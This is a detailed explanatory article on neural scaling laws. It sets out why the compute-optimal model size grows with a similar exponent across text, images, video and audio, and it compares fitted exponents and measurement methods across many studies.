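# Why the compute-optimal model size scales similarly across text, images and audio: the theories and their predictions

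## Loss, compute and the best model size

Neural scaling laws are formulas, fitted to experiments, that relate a neural network's prediction error to its size, the amount of data it trains on and the computation used in training. Laboratories use them mainly to plan large training runs. A laboratory can rarely afford to train its largest model twice, so it trains many small models and extrapolates from them to choose, among other things, the size of the large one. For any fixed budget of computation, some model size gives the lowest error. A larger model would have to stop training too early, and a smaller one would lack the capacity to make use of all the data it could process within the budget. As the budget grows, the best size grows approximately as a power law.

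In *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020), Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI compared this curve across several kinds of data. They trained the same type of network on images, video, mathematics problems and captioned pictures, and compared the results with earlier ones for text. In every case the best model size rose with roughly the 0.7th power of compute, which they had not expected. Later work on text revised its exponent to about 0.5, and there is less evidence for audio. The error fell with scale at quite different rates for different kinds of data, so a theory has to explain why they share a rule for the best size but not a rate of improvement. The explanation also matters for forecasting. Predicting what a large model of protein sequences could do before one exists requires deciding which regularities will carry over from text, and that depends on where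 the regularities come from.

### What the loss measures

The networks process a sequence of tokens and predict each token from those before it. In text, a token is a word or a fragment of one, and Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. Henighan and colleagues turned photographs into sequences by shrinking them to between 8 and 32 pixels a side and treating each pixel's red, green and blue values as separate tokens, so a 32-by-32 image became 3,072 tokens. For larger pictures, they used a second network to compress each image into a few hundred codes from a fixed list, and a clip of 16 video frames became 4,096 such codes. Whatever the modality (the kind of data, such as text, images, video, audio or protein sequences), the network then receives a list of whole numbers.

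At each position, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the actual next token, averaged over many tokens. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. A token assigned a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 0.69 nats, and one assigned 0.01 has a loss of 4.6 nats.

Even a perfect predictor pays something. Take a fair coin. The best possible model gives heads and tails one half each, and its loss is 0.69 nats per toss for ever, because the coin really is unpredictable. A worse model that gives heads 0.8 pays 0.92 nats on average. The difference, 0.22 nats, is the price of its mistaken belief. This division holds in general. If P is the true distribution of the data and Q the distribution that the model has learned, then

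cross-entropy loss = S(P) + KL(P‖Q)

where S(P) is the entropy, the unpredictability of the data themselves, and KL(P‖Q) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when Q matches P and positive otherwise. The entropy is the irreducible loss, which no model can remove. The divergence is the reducible loss, and it is the only part that falls with scale.

Researchers do not observe the two parts of the loss separately. They train models of increasing size, fit a curve to the losses and estimate the level at which it would flatten. To treat that level as the entropy, they must assume, as Henighan and colleagues acknowledge, that an infinitely large network with infinite data would model the distribution exactly. For tiny images the procedure looks sound. Two different extrapolations put the entropy of an 8-by-8 photograph at 602 and 599 nats, and models with about a billion parameters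 came within a few nats of it. For text the entropy is much less certain. In 2020 even the largest language models gave no meaningful estimate. Two later fits to much the same set of training runs gave 1.69 and 1.82 nats per token, a gap that matters because the reducible loss of a good model is only a few tenths of a nat.

### Power laws, exponents and coefficients

A power law, y = c·x^(−p), is a straight line on a graph with logarithmic axes, with slope −p and a height set by c. If reducible loss falls with model size with exponent α, a model ten times larger has 10^(−α) times the reducible loss, anywhere on the line. Zhao and Ren (2026) point out in *Foundations of the Scaling Law* that halving the reducible loss takes 2^(1/α) times the resource. That factor is about 7 for α = 0.35 and 1,024 for α = 0.1. The straight line covers only a middle stretch, between a plateau where the model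 has too little data to learn anything and the floor where loss stops falling.

The coefficients in the fitted formula depend on how the data is split into tokens, but the exponents do not. For example, splitting the same text into tokens half as long doubles every token count, and the coefficients change to absorb that factor. Kaplan and colleagues accordingly wrote that their coefficients depend on the vocabulary and have no fundamental meaning. Agreement between modalities is therefore interesting mainly when the exponents agree.

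Even exponents can be compared only if the fits treat the floor the same way. Kaplan and colleagues fitted a power law to the loss of their language models without subtracting a floor, and found that the loss fell with model size with an exponent of 0.076. A more recent fit to text, with the floor subtracted, gives 0.348. The two figures do not really contradict each other, because leaving a constant in the loss lowers the fitted exponent.

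### Finding the best size

Three quantities enter the calculation. N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network. D is the number of tokens that it processes in training. C is the compute, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOPs, which are single additions or multiplications. In the forward pass, which produces a prediction, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters, costs about twice as much again. That makes six operations per parameter per token, so

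C ≈ 6ND

and a fixed budget is a straightforward trade: twice the parameters, half the tokens.

The standard formula for how loss depends on N and D comes from DeepMind, where Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 language models of between 70 million and 16 billion parameters. They proposed

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the irreducible loss, A/N^α is the extra loss from the model's finite size, and B/D^β is the extra loss from training on finitely many tokens. A and B are coefficients, and α and β are the loss exponents for size and data.

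Once the budget is settled, the choice of N determines D, because D = C/(6N). Substituting this into the law leaves a function of N alone:

L = E + A·N^(−α) + B·(6/C)^β·N^β

The size term falls as N grows and the data term rises, so the loss has a valley. At the bottom its slope is zero. Differentiating with respect to N, setting the result to zero and multiplying through by N gives

α·A/N^α = β·B/D^β

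This is a balance condition. At the best size, making the model one percent larger lowers the size term by just as much as the lost one percent of tokens raises the data term. Zhao and Ren show that there is only one such point, since the reducible loss is strictly convex in the logarithm of N. Putting D = C/(6N) back in and solving for N gives

N_opt = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β)) · (C/6)^(β/(α+β))

The best size is thus a power law in compute, N_opt ∝ C^a, with the allocation exponent

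a = β/(α+β)

The best number of tokens grows as compute to the power 1 − a = α/(α+β). A, B and the factor 6 affect only the coefficient.

In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI reconstructed 240 of the DeepMind runs from a published figure. They refitted the law and got E = 1.82, A = 482, α = 0.348, B = 2,085 and β = 0.366. For a budget of 10^21 operations, their formula gives the following losses.

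| Parameters N | Tokens D | Size term | Data term | Loss (nats per token) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 billion | 240 billion | 0.41 | 0.14 | 2.37 |
| 2.8 billion | 60 billion | 0.25 | 0.24 | 2.31 |
| 11 billion | 15 billion | 0.15 | 0.40 | 2.37 |

The middle row is the optimum, at about 21 tokens per parameter. A model four times larger or smaller than this optimum has a total loss less than 3% worse. Choosing the wrong size therefore does little harm, but a is hard to measure, because small errors in the losses can move the apparent minimum a long way. The direct way to find the optimum is an isoFLOP sweep, which means training models of many sizes with the same compute and finding the one with the lowest loss. Hoffmann and colleagues did this at nine compute budgets, fitted a parabola to the losses at each budget, and fitted a power law to the minima, which gave a = 0.49.

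A larger β favors putting a growing compute budget into parameters, even though it means that loss falls faster with data. Because the data term shrinks so quickly, a modest increase in tokens keeps it in balance with the size term, which leaves the rest of the budget for parameters.

Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by β gives a = 1/(1 + α/β), so a depends only on the ratio of the two exponents. Whenever α = β, a is one half, whatever value they share. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) show the same thing in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* using tokens per parameter, which at the optimum vary as C^((α−β)/(α+β)) and so stay constant when the exponents are equal. A ratio α/β of one half gives a = 0.67 and a ratio of two gives a = 0.33, so a fourfold difference in the ratio produces only a twofold difference in a. Two modalities can therefore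 have a fairly similar a even if their ratios α/β are not very similar.

The value of a strongly affects the best model size when compute increases a lot. The fit by Besiroglu and colleagues has a ≈ 0.51, so with 100 times the compute the best model has about 11 times the parameters and trains on about 9 times the tokens. With the value that Kaplan and colleagues found, a = 0.73, it has about 29 times the parameters and trains on only 3.5 times the tokens. Starting from the middle row of the table, the same increase gives a model of 29 billion parameters trained on 570 billion tokens with the first value, and 80 billion parameters and 210 billion tokens with the second. Hoffmann and colleagues tested the difference at full scale by training Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, on the same compute as DeepMind's Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and about 300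 billion training tokens. Chinchilla beat Gopher on a wide range of tasks.

The derivation yields one more exponent. When N follows N_opt, the size term A/N^α falls as C^(−αa), and αa is αβ/(α+β). The data term falls with exactly the same power. So the reducible loss of a compute-optimal model, one that reaches the lowest loss possible for its budget, falls as C^(−γ) with

γ = αβ/(α+β)

or, equivalently, 1/γ = 1/α + 1/β. It is always smaller than either α or β, because extra compute has to pay for both parameters and tokens. For the fit above γ is about 0.18, and ten times the compute removes about a third of the reducible loss.

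The additive law is an approximation. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues at Meta found in *Skaling* (2026) that it errs systematically where N and D are badly out of balance, because it ignores the interaction between size and data. They raise the sum of the two terms to a power k, so that L = (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k + E. On their own grid of runs, this cut the average error in predicting the largest models from 5.2% to 0.7%. Raising a positive quantity to a positive power does not move its minimum, so a is still β/(α+β), while γ is multiplied by k. However, the fitted values of α and β change, and at the largest budgets the two laws disagree about the best number of tokens per parameter by a factor of 100, so the formula is more reliable than any particular number computed from it.

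A second limit of the law is that it assumes the model never trains on the same data twice. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) adds a term for overfitting, in which a model memorises data that it sees repeatedly. With plentiful data the paper recovers the same a, but with a fixed stock of unique data the best size reaches a ceiling, however much compute is available. For a modality with little data, this ceiling may matter more than the exponent.

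### Two domains with the same rule

If α and β were both 0.05 in domain X and both 0.5 in domain Y, a would be 1/2 in each. IsoFLOP sweeps in the two domains would give the same slope for the best model size against compute, and the best way to scale up in either domain would be to multiply parameters and tokens by equal factors.

X and Y otherwise differ greatly. In X, γ is 0.025, so ten times the compute cuts the reducible loss by about 6%. In Y, γ is 0.25, and the same increase cuts it by 44%. Halving the reducible loss takes 16 times the compute in Y but 2^40 times, about a trillion, in X, so for practical purposes the loss in X has stopped falling.

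Domains can also have the same γ but different a. A domain with α = 0.1 and β = 0.3 has a = 0.75, and one with the values swapped has a = 0.25, yet γ is 0.075 in both. A shared allocation exponent therefore determines how to split a compute budget in a new domain, but not how fast performance there will improve with compute.

### What an explanation would have to show

Since a depends only on α/β, a shared ratio is enough to explain a shared a. The exponents α and β may differ between modalities as long as they change in proportion. A theory of this kind needs some property of the data that contributes the same factor to both exponents, so that it cancels in the ratio. It predicts that domains with a small α also have a small β, and it allows γ to vary, as in X and Y.

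A stronger claim is that both exponents are the same in every domain. Liu and Gore (2026) argue for a version of it in *Neural Scaling Universality*. They propose that general features of the network and its training set the exponents of present language models, giving α = β = 1/3 and hence a = 1/2 and γ = 1/6, while the details of data and architecture change only the coefficients. They borrow the physicists' term universality class for a group of systems that share exponents in this way. Their evidence comes from language models, so applying the claim to images or audio is an extrapolation. If it held there, ten times the compute would remove about 32% of the reducible loss in any domain, and forecasting would be much easier because small experiments would need to measure only the coefficients. The claim is also easier to refute, because a single modality with a reliably different α would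 be enough, and the loss exponents that Henighan and colleagues measured do differ.

The similarity across modalities may also come from the way it was measured. Henighan and colleagues used one type of network and one procedure in every modality, so any bias in the procedure would have pushed all their estimates in the same direction. Fitting errors can cause such a bias. Hoffmann and colleagues' program stopped too early when fitting the additive law, and Besiroglu and colleagues found that running it to convergence raises a from 0.45 to 0.51. The way researchers count parameters matters more. Schaeffer and colleagues added a constant to the size of every DeepMind model, which roughly mimics the difference between counting and omitting the table that converts tokens into vectors. As the constant went from minus 40 million to plus 40 million, the fitted α rose from 0.20 to 0.48 while β showed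 no trend. With β at about 0.37, that would lower a from 0.65 to 0.43 for the same training runs.

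## What has been measured in text, images, video and audio

The claim that the best model size follows much the same rule in every modality rests on ten power-law fits that Henighan and colleagues published in 2020, none of them for audio. Their image models trained on about 100 million web images, some as raw pixels at three resolutions and some as compressed codes in two encodings. Their video models trained on about 100 hours of short clips. Other models trained on small images paired with captions, predicting either the image from the caption or the caption from the image. Another set trained on computer-generated mathematics problems, with the loss computed only on the answer tokens. For text, they combined Kaplan and colleagues' formula for the best model size with a loss curve from GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model.

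The networks ranged from about 10,000 to about a billion parameters. For each one, the researchers plotted the loss against the compute used so far in training. At any given compute budget, the network with the lowest curve has the best size. They fitted a power law to these best sizes to get a, and used the corresponding losses to get γ. They got α from separate fits to networks that they trained as close to convergence as they could.

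| Data | α | γ | a, measured | γ/α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.070 | 0.048 | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| Images, 8×8 pixels | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.64 | 0.79 |
| Images, 16×16 pixels | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| Images, 32×32 pixels | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.65 | 0.77 |
| Images, 256 codes | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.64 | 0.85 |
| Images, 1,024 codes | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.70 | 0.86 |
| Picture from caption | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.94 |
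| Caption from picture | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.72 | 1.07 |
| Video, codes | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| Mathematics | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.69 | 1.06 |

The measured values of a lie between 0.64 and 0.75, while those of γ range from 0.048 to 0.19. The text value of γ is not really comparable because it was fitted without a loss floor, but the other nine differ by a factor of almost two. The contrast is clearest across the three pixel resolutions, where the images are the same and only the resolution differs. From 8 to 32 pixels a side, γ falls from 0.19 to 0.10, so halving the reducible loss takes about 1,000 times the compute instead of about 40 times. Over the same range a is nearly unchanged, at 0.64 for one resolution and 0.65 for the other.

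Outside text, the compute-optimal model sizes are also close. For a budget of one petaflop-day (8.6×10^19 operations), the fits give 180 to 310 million parameters for video and every kind of image, about 110 million for mathematics, and 1.3 billion for text.

### Checking the table against itself

The last column of the table is a consistency check. Under the additive law γ = αa, so a should equal γ/α, with or without the extra power that Videau and colleagues add. The ratio is close to the measured a for text (0.69 against 0.73) and for 16-by-16 images (0.73 against 0.75). In the other eight rows the two differ by 0.12 or more. For mathematics the ratio is above 1, which is impossible under the law. An a above 1 would mean that the best number of tokens shrinks as the budget grows. The two caption rows are weaker evidence, because there α describes the picture part of the loss and γ the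 combined loss.

Rounding explains little of this. Even with every digit rounded in the most helpful direction, the video ratio would be only 0.62, against a measured 0.71. A likelier cause is that Henighan and colleagues fitted one floor to the size curve and another to the compute curve, and the two often differ. For video they got 1.01 nats per token from size and 0.95 from compute. A higher floor steepens the power law above it, so α comes out too large relative to γ and the ratio too small, as in the table. In the two rows for compressed images the floors differ the other way (3.99 from size and 4.09 from compute for the coarser encoding), and there the ratio is too large. The mathematics floors, 0.28 from size and 0.14 from compute, should make the ratio too small, but it is not. The researchers suspect that weight decay, a training technique that pulls parameters towards zero, distorted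 the compute curve. Neither mathematics floor can be right, since the answer to a problem follows from the question and the true entropy is zero.

The typical mismatch is therefore about 0.15, larger than the whole spread of 0.11 in the measured a. The measured a is not necessarily off by 0.15, because you can find which of several networks has the lowest loss without estimating the floor. It may well be the most reliable number in each row, but in that case α and γ are too rough to confirm it.

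A small error in a also produces a larger error in the estimate of how compute grows with data. For 16-by-16 images, the researchers calculated how compute C grows with the number of training tokens D at the optimum. Tokens grow as C^(1−a), so with a = 0.74, compute grows as D^3.9. Changing a by 5% in either direction moves the exponent of D to 3.4 or 4.5. They needed the calculation because two of their trends conflict. Extrapolated far enough, the loss predicted from compute falls below the best loss that the corresponding amount of data allows. One of the trends has to bend before that point, but they could not tell which.

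Another weakness of the video result is its small dataset, which has 700,000 clips of 4,096 tokens each, or about 2.9 billion tokens. According to the fitted formula, the best model for one petaflop-day of compute has 300 million parameters and processes 48 billion tokens, or about 17 passes through the clips. The additive law assumes fresh data, so the video value of 0.71 deserves less confidence than the image values, which came from a dataset about a hundred times larger.

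### Seven kinds of data, one fitting procedure

In *Scaling Laws for Generative Mixed-Modal Language Models* (2023), Aghajanyan, Yu and colleagues at Meta added speech to the kinds of data measured. They trained networks of seven sizes, from 8 million to 6.7 billion parameters, on 5, 10 and 100 billion tokens of each of seven kinds of data. They counted two datasets as different modalities if the perplexity (the exponential of the loss) on one was more than three times that on the other, so computer code and chemical formulas were modalities of their own. They encoded each image as 1,024 tokens and each second of speech as 50. The training objective was a variant of next-token prediction in which the network sometimes has to fill a gap in the middle of the sequence.

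They fitted the additive law to each kind of data and published α and β. The values of a and γ below follow from α and β.

| Data | α | β | a = β/(α+β) | γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.46 | 0.17 |
| Molecules | 0.37 | 0.26 | 0.41 | 0.15 |
| Speech with transcripts | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| Speech | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.44 | 0.14 |
| Text | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| Images | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.50 | 0.07 |
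| Images with captions | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.48 | 0.06 |

Aghajanyan and colleagues called the scaling dynamics "fundamentally different across modalities", and they were right about the rate of improvement. Halving the reducible loss takes about 60 times the compute for code and more than 100,000 times for captioned images. But they did not compute a, the exponent for compute-optimal model size, which varies much less. Code has almost three times the α of images, but its a is only 0.04 lower. The values of a range from 0.41 to 0.55, centered a little below 0.5 rather than at 0.7.

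Across the seven rows, α and β have a correlation of about 0.9, as expected if some property of the data cancels in their ratio. However, the fitting procedure could produce some of that correlation by itself. Each fit uses a single floor for both terms, and a floor set too high makes both steeper. With only three dataset sizes per modality, the data do not determine the floor very well. The correlation is therefore suggestive, but someone would need to reproduce it with better-determined floors before using it to support a theory.

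### Images and text in one model

Two later studies trained networks on images and text together. In both, the network takes in images directly as small patches and predicts only text, so the loss doesn't measure how well it predicts images.

Shukor, Fini and colleagues (2025) trained 457 models for *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models*. Their main design, a single network that takes in both image patches and words from the first layer, gave α = 0.301, β = 0.335 and a = 0.53, so parameters and tokens should grow at nearly the same rate. Measured separately by data type, a was 0.52 for plain text, 0.52 for captions and 0.53 for documents that mix pictures with text. A training mixture with 45% captions and 10% plain text gave a = 0.53, while one with 20% captions and 40% plain text gave 0.58, so more image tokens shifted the balance slightly towards data.

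The result changed much more when Shukor and colleagues used a mixture of experts, or sparse model. Each token in such a model passes through only a few of many parallel sub-networks, so most parameters are inactive for any given token. Counting only active parameters, they found α = 0.71 and a = 0.36. They attribute the shift to the model's large number of inactive parameters.

Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch*, also trained sparse models and counted only active parameters, but their exponents were above one half. For the loss on text data, a was about 0.65 at every mixture they tried. For the loss on image-text data, it fell from 0.69 to 0.62 as they raised the number of multimodal tokens from a tenth to three tenths of the number of text tokens. They call this shift modest, and it is similar in direction and size to the one Shukor's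 team found. The gap between 0.36 and 0.65 for two sparse image-text models is far larger than either shift. Part of the reason may be that Wu and colleagues read the losses for smaller budgets from the middle of longer runs, a shortcut that also helps explain why Kaplan's value for text is higher than Chinchilla's.

### Pixels and diffusion

In *Rethinking Generative Image Pretraining* (2025), Yan, Liang and colleagues at Google DeepMind returned to predicting images pixel by pixel. They say that Henighan's image exponents overstate the benefit of larger models because of that shortcut, so they ran an isoFLOP sweep with 35 separate training runs at each of three resolutions. At 32 by 32 pixels, the best model size grew with compute at an exponent below Henighan's 0.65. The exponent increased as the resolution rose from 16 to 64 pixels a side, a trend absent from Henighan's exponents at three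 resolutions (0.64, 0.75 and 0.65).

Two studies that used different methods agree more closely on the coefficient than on the exponent. Yan and colleagues found that raw pixels need more than 400 tokens per parameter, compared with about 20 for text. Henighan's formula for the same resolution gives about 330 at one petaflop-day.

Most image generators today are trained by diffusion rather than by predicting tokens in sequence. The network receives a picture mixed with random noise and learns to recover the picture. The loss is a squared error, so its minimum is no longer the entropy of the data. In *Abra*, Chickering, Lin and colleagues (2026) at Luma AI trained a family of these models with 60 million to 2 billion parameters, using compute budgets from 10^19 to 10^22 operations. Each picture became a grid of 1,024 compressed patches. At all but the smallest budgets, the best ratio was about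 200 image tokens per parameter. A constant ratio means a = 0.5. This is a fairly strict test, because a = 0.55 would have halved the ratio over a thousandfold increase in compute. However, the loss changes very little near the best ratio, and training a model on twice the best number of tokens raises the loss by less than 0.5%.

Other diffusion results point to faster growth in model size. According to Chickering and colleagues, Liang and colleagues found this in 2024 for text-to-image models trained with less than 10^19 operations. *Towards Precise Scaling Laws for Video Diffusion Transformers* (2024) includes a fit for single images with exponents of 0.29 for model size and 0.42 for tokens, which give a ≈ 0.59. For a model of 1.07 billion parameters, the fit predicted a loss of 0.6414 and the actual loss was 0.6340, an error of 1.2%. But the fitted floor of 0.6183 makes up almost all of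 this loss, and the fit overestimated the reducible part by nearly half. *HunyuanVideo* (2024), a paper on a large video generator, describes the same kind of fit for image models of 92 million to 6.6 billion parameters. The generator's developers used the fit to choose model and dataset sizes.

Text allows a cleaner comparison of training objectives, because one can change the objective and keep the data. *Scaling Behavior of Discrete Diffusion Language Models* (2025) covers networks of 25 to 570 million parameters that learn to restore corrupted text. For every type of corruption, the best model size grew faster with compute than it does under published scaling laws for next-token prediction. If the objective can change the exponent *a* within one modality, then comparing, for example, next-token prediction on text with diffusion on images mixes the effect of the objective with that of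 the modality.

The best split of compute between model size and data also depends on the metric. When Chickering and colleagues replaced the loss with measures of image quality, the best split grew the data faster than the model under two measures and the model faster than the data under two others. Yan's team likewise found different best splits for classifying images and for completing them. All values of a in this section therefore refer to the training loss.

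### Audio

Audio has the least evidence and the widest disagreement. *Scaling Open Discrete Audio Foundation Models* (Manakul, Gan and colleagues, 2026), which introduced the SODA models, reported the first isoFLOP sweep for models that predict full-detail sound. Earlier work on speech, including Cuervo and Marxer (2024), had used only "semantic" codes, which keep roughly what a speaker says and discard how it sounds. SODA's encoder keeps both and turns each second of sound into 100 tokens, compared with about four for a transcript of the same second. The training data were 95% speech with interleaved transcripts and 5% ordinary text. The team trained 64 models with 77 million to 4.2 billion parameters at seven compute budgets between 3×10^18 and 3×10^20 operations.

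The parabola fits gave N_opt ∝ C^0.367 and D_opt ∝ C^0.579. These exponents add up to 0.946, although C = 6ND requires them to add up to 1, because the team fitted loss against model size and loss against tokens separately, and nothing forced the two minima at a budget to describe the same model. The first exponent gives a model-size exponent of a = 0.37, and the second implies a = 0.42. Fitting the additive law to all 64 runs gives a = 0.39, with α = 0.684 and β = 0.439. The uncertainty from the fitting method is therefore about 0.05, and in every version the optimal amount of data grows faster than the optimal model size. The best ratio of tokens to parameters rises from about 13 at 10^20 operations to a projected 58 at 10^23.

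Manakul and colleagues explain this by arguing that an audio token carries less information than a text token, so a model needs more tokens to learn as much. They cite the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which found data exponents between 0.42 and 0.55 for text of differing quality and explained the higher ones in the same way. The argument is sound for the coefficient but weaker for the exponent. A uniformly lower information density would act like splitting text into shorter tokens, which changes B but not β or a. For density to change the exponent, its effect would have to vary with scale, for instance if models learned the word-like codes early and the acoustic detail only much later. The team also gives a simpler possible explanation, which is that isoFLOP curves tend to flatten at larger scales and their compute budgets were small.

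Eight months later, Khandelwal, Tarun and colleagues (2026) reached the opposite conclusion about audio in *Scaling Laws for Multimodal Data Mixtures*. They ran 268 sparse models on text, images and audio, separately and in combination, and fitted one joint law to all of them. The fit gives a = 0.50 for text, 0.50 for vision and 0.62 for audio, so it favors larger models for audio, while SODA's favors more data. They suggest two reasons for the disagreement, their sparse networks and their more heavily filtered recordings. Their encoder also produces 40 tokens a second instead of 100.

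Their audio value is uncertain enough to weaken the contrast. They refitted the law four times, leaving out one model size each time, and got an audio β of 0.467 with a standard deviation of 0.169. Changing β alone by one standard deviation in either direction gives values of a from 0.45 to 0.64. For vision, the main text gives α = 0.50 but the appendix gives 0.568, which would lower a to 0.47. Khandelwal and colleagues also count the table that converts tokens into vectors as part of the model. It makes up 45% of their smallest network and 13% of their largest, and leaving it out would probably raise every a by about 0.03. Their vision and audio losses also include the text that accompanies the pictures and recordings, which makes the results for the three modalities somewhat more alike.

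### How similar the exponents are

The table collects the values by modality. Where a study gives no range of budgets, the fourth column has the range of model sizes.

| Data | Tokens | Objective | Operations or model size | a | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | word fragments | next token | 70 million to 16 billion parameters | 0.49 | Hoffmann and colleagues |
| Text | word fragments | next token, with gaps | 2×10^17 to 4×10^21 | 0.55 | Aghajanyan and colleagues |
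| Text | word fragments | next token, sparse model | 10^18 to 10^21 | 0.50 | Khandelwal and colleagues |
| Text | word fragments | next token, sparse model | up to 5×10^21 | 0.65 | Wu and colleagues |
| Images | pixels or codes | next token | 10^4 to 10^9 parameters | 0.64–0.75 | Henighan and colleagues |
| Images | pixels, 32×32 | next token | up to 7×10^19 | below 0.65 | Yan and colleagues |
| Images | codes | next token, with gaps | 2×10^17 to 4×10^21 | 0.50 | Aghajanyan and colleagues |
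| Images with text | codes | next token, sparse model | 10^18 to 10^21 | 0.47–0.50 | Khandelwal and colleagues |
| Images with text | patches | next text token | 5×10^17 to 7×10^21 | 0.52–0.58 | Shukor and colleagues |
| Images with text | patches | next text token, sparse model | 0.3 to 4 billion active parameters | 0.36 | Shukor and colleagues |
| Images | compressed patches | diffusion | 10^19 to 10^22 | 0.50 | Chickering and colleagues |
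| Video | codes | next token | 10^4 to 10^9 parameters | 0.71 | Henighan and colleagues |
| Speech | 50 codes a second | next token, with gaps | 2×10^17 to 4×10^21 | 0.44 | Aghajanyan and colleagues |
| Speech with text | 100 codes a second | next token | 3×10^18 to 3×10^20 | 0.37–0.42 | Manakul and colleagues |
| Speech with text | 40 codes a second | next token, sparse model | 10^18 to 10^21 | 0.62 | Khandelwal and colleagues |

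All the values lie between 0.36 and 0.75, which is a wide range in practice. With a hundred times the compute, the best model grows about 5-fold at one end and 32-fold at the other, and the ratio α/β varies by a factor of five. But the differences between studies are about twice as large as those between modalities. Within one study, the modalities differ by 0.11 (Henighan), 0.14 (Aghajanyan) or 0.12 (Khandelwal). For a single modality, the studies differ by about 0.25, and this holds for text (0.49 to 0.73, with Kaplan's value), images and speech. The studies also disagree on the order of the modalities. Speech has a lower a than text in Aghajanyan's fits and a higher one in Khandelwal's.

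Scaling is similar across modalities in the sense that a is near one half in every modality measured with a proper sweep, and any real differences are probably no larger than the 0.1 or so that present methods can resolve. Video has not had a proper sweep, and its one usable number comes from an old method and a small dataset. The loss exponent α varies more, differing threefold between images and code even when one team fits both in the same way.

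## How far shared methods produce the similarity

The exponents measured in 2020 may have agreed at about 0.7 across modalities because the same measuring procedure introduced the same error in each one.

1. Henighan and colleagues used one type of network, one way of counting parameters, one formula for compute and one way of finding the best size for every kind of data.
2. The text value in their comparison, 0.73, came from Kaplan and colleagues, who worked in much the same way.
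3. Later work lowered the text value to about 0.5, and the reasons lay in the procedure, not in the text.
4. The same procedure should therefore have inflated the values for images, video and mathematics, so the agreement at 0.7 is at least partly a shared error.

Henighan and colleagues did use a common procedure. They trained only transformers, the type of network behind nearly all language models. They excluded the tables that convert tokens to vectors from the parameter count N, and calculated training compute C as 6N times the number of tokens processed. Every model had a 3,000-step warm-up, a period at the start of training in which the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters) rises from near zero.

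The similarity between text and the other modalities depends partly on a correction made only for text. Kaplan and colleagues reported two exponents for the best model size, a raw value of 0.88 and a value of 0.73 after correcting for inefficiently large batches early in training. Henighan's team used the corrected value for text but did not correct the exponents for other data, because that would have required extra experiments in each domain. The raw value for text is well above the exponents for the other modalities, which lay between 0.64 and 0.75.

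### Why the exponent for text fell

Hoffmann and colleagues suspected that the learning-rate schedule explained why their result differed from Kaplan's. Kaplan's team had used one long schedule for every run, so the runs that mattered for small budgets ended before the learning rate had come down. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues tested this with more than 900 training runs in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024). They reproduced Kaplan's procedure on two collections of web text, using 16 transformers of 5 million to 901 million parameters, and then changed features of the procedure one after another.

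| Procedure | a, OpenWebText2 | a, RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|
| Kaplan's procedure | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Output layer included in N and C | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Warm-up shortened for small models | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Learning rate decays to suit each budget | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Batch size and learning rate tuned to model size, no decay | 0.52 | 0.50 |

The learning-rate schedule has little effect on which model size is best. Matching the decay to each budget lowered a by only 0.03, and a reaches 0.5 in the last row, where the learning rate never decays. Decay does lower the loss, and by more at larger budgets.

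The biggest change was in how compute was counted. A language model's output layer gives every token in the vocabulary a score, and Kaplan's team did not count the compute it uses. Schaeffer and colleagues show that multiplying all the model sizes by a constant changes the coefficient A but not the exponent α, so the omission would have been harmless if it had removed the same fraction from every model. But the output layer used about 10% of the compute in Porian's largest models and about 90% in the smallest, so leaving it out changed the slope of the line, and therefore the exponent.

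The warm-up error also shrinks with scale. Kaplan's warm-up lasted 3,000 steps, or about 1.6 billion tokens, whatever the size of the model. At small budgets the best run would have been shorter than that, so small models had to train on more tokens than they needed to finish the warm-up. Beyond that point, the best number of tokens grew only slowly with compute, and most of each budget increase went into parameters. Porian and colleagues replaced the fixed warm-up with one whose length in tokens equals the model's number of parameters. The fixed batch of 524,288 tokens also gave small models only a few hundred updates in a whole run, and tuning the batch size fixed this. On RefinedWeb, the best number of tokens per parameter ranged from 8 to 1,536 across the budgets before the corrections, and from 14 to 16 after all of them.

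Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, reached a similar conclusion almost entirely by algebra. When designers enlarge a transformer, they usually increase its width and its number of layers together, so the parameters inside the layers grow as the cube of the width. The token tables grow only in proportion to the width. Writing N for the parameters without the tables, the total is therefore

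N_total = N + ω·N^(1/3)

where ω is about 47,000 for the DeepMind models. The two parts are equal at about 10 million parameters. Far below that size the tables dominate, N_total grows as N^(1/3), and the size term A/N_total^α falls only as N^(−α/3). Replacing α by α/3 in the formula for the allocation exponent gives

a = β/(α/3 + β)

The exponents from Besiroglu and colleagues give a scaling exponent of 0.76 for small models and 0.51 for large ones. Pearce and Song generated artificial loss curves from the Chinchilla law for 20 models spanning Kaplan's range of sizes, then fitted the best sizes without counting the embedding tables. They got an exponent of 0.78, or 0.74 with Hoffmann's original coefficients. So if the Chinchilla law were exactly true, Kaplan's team would still have found roughly the exponent they published.

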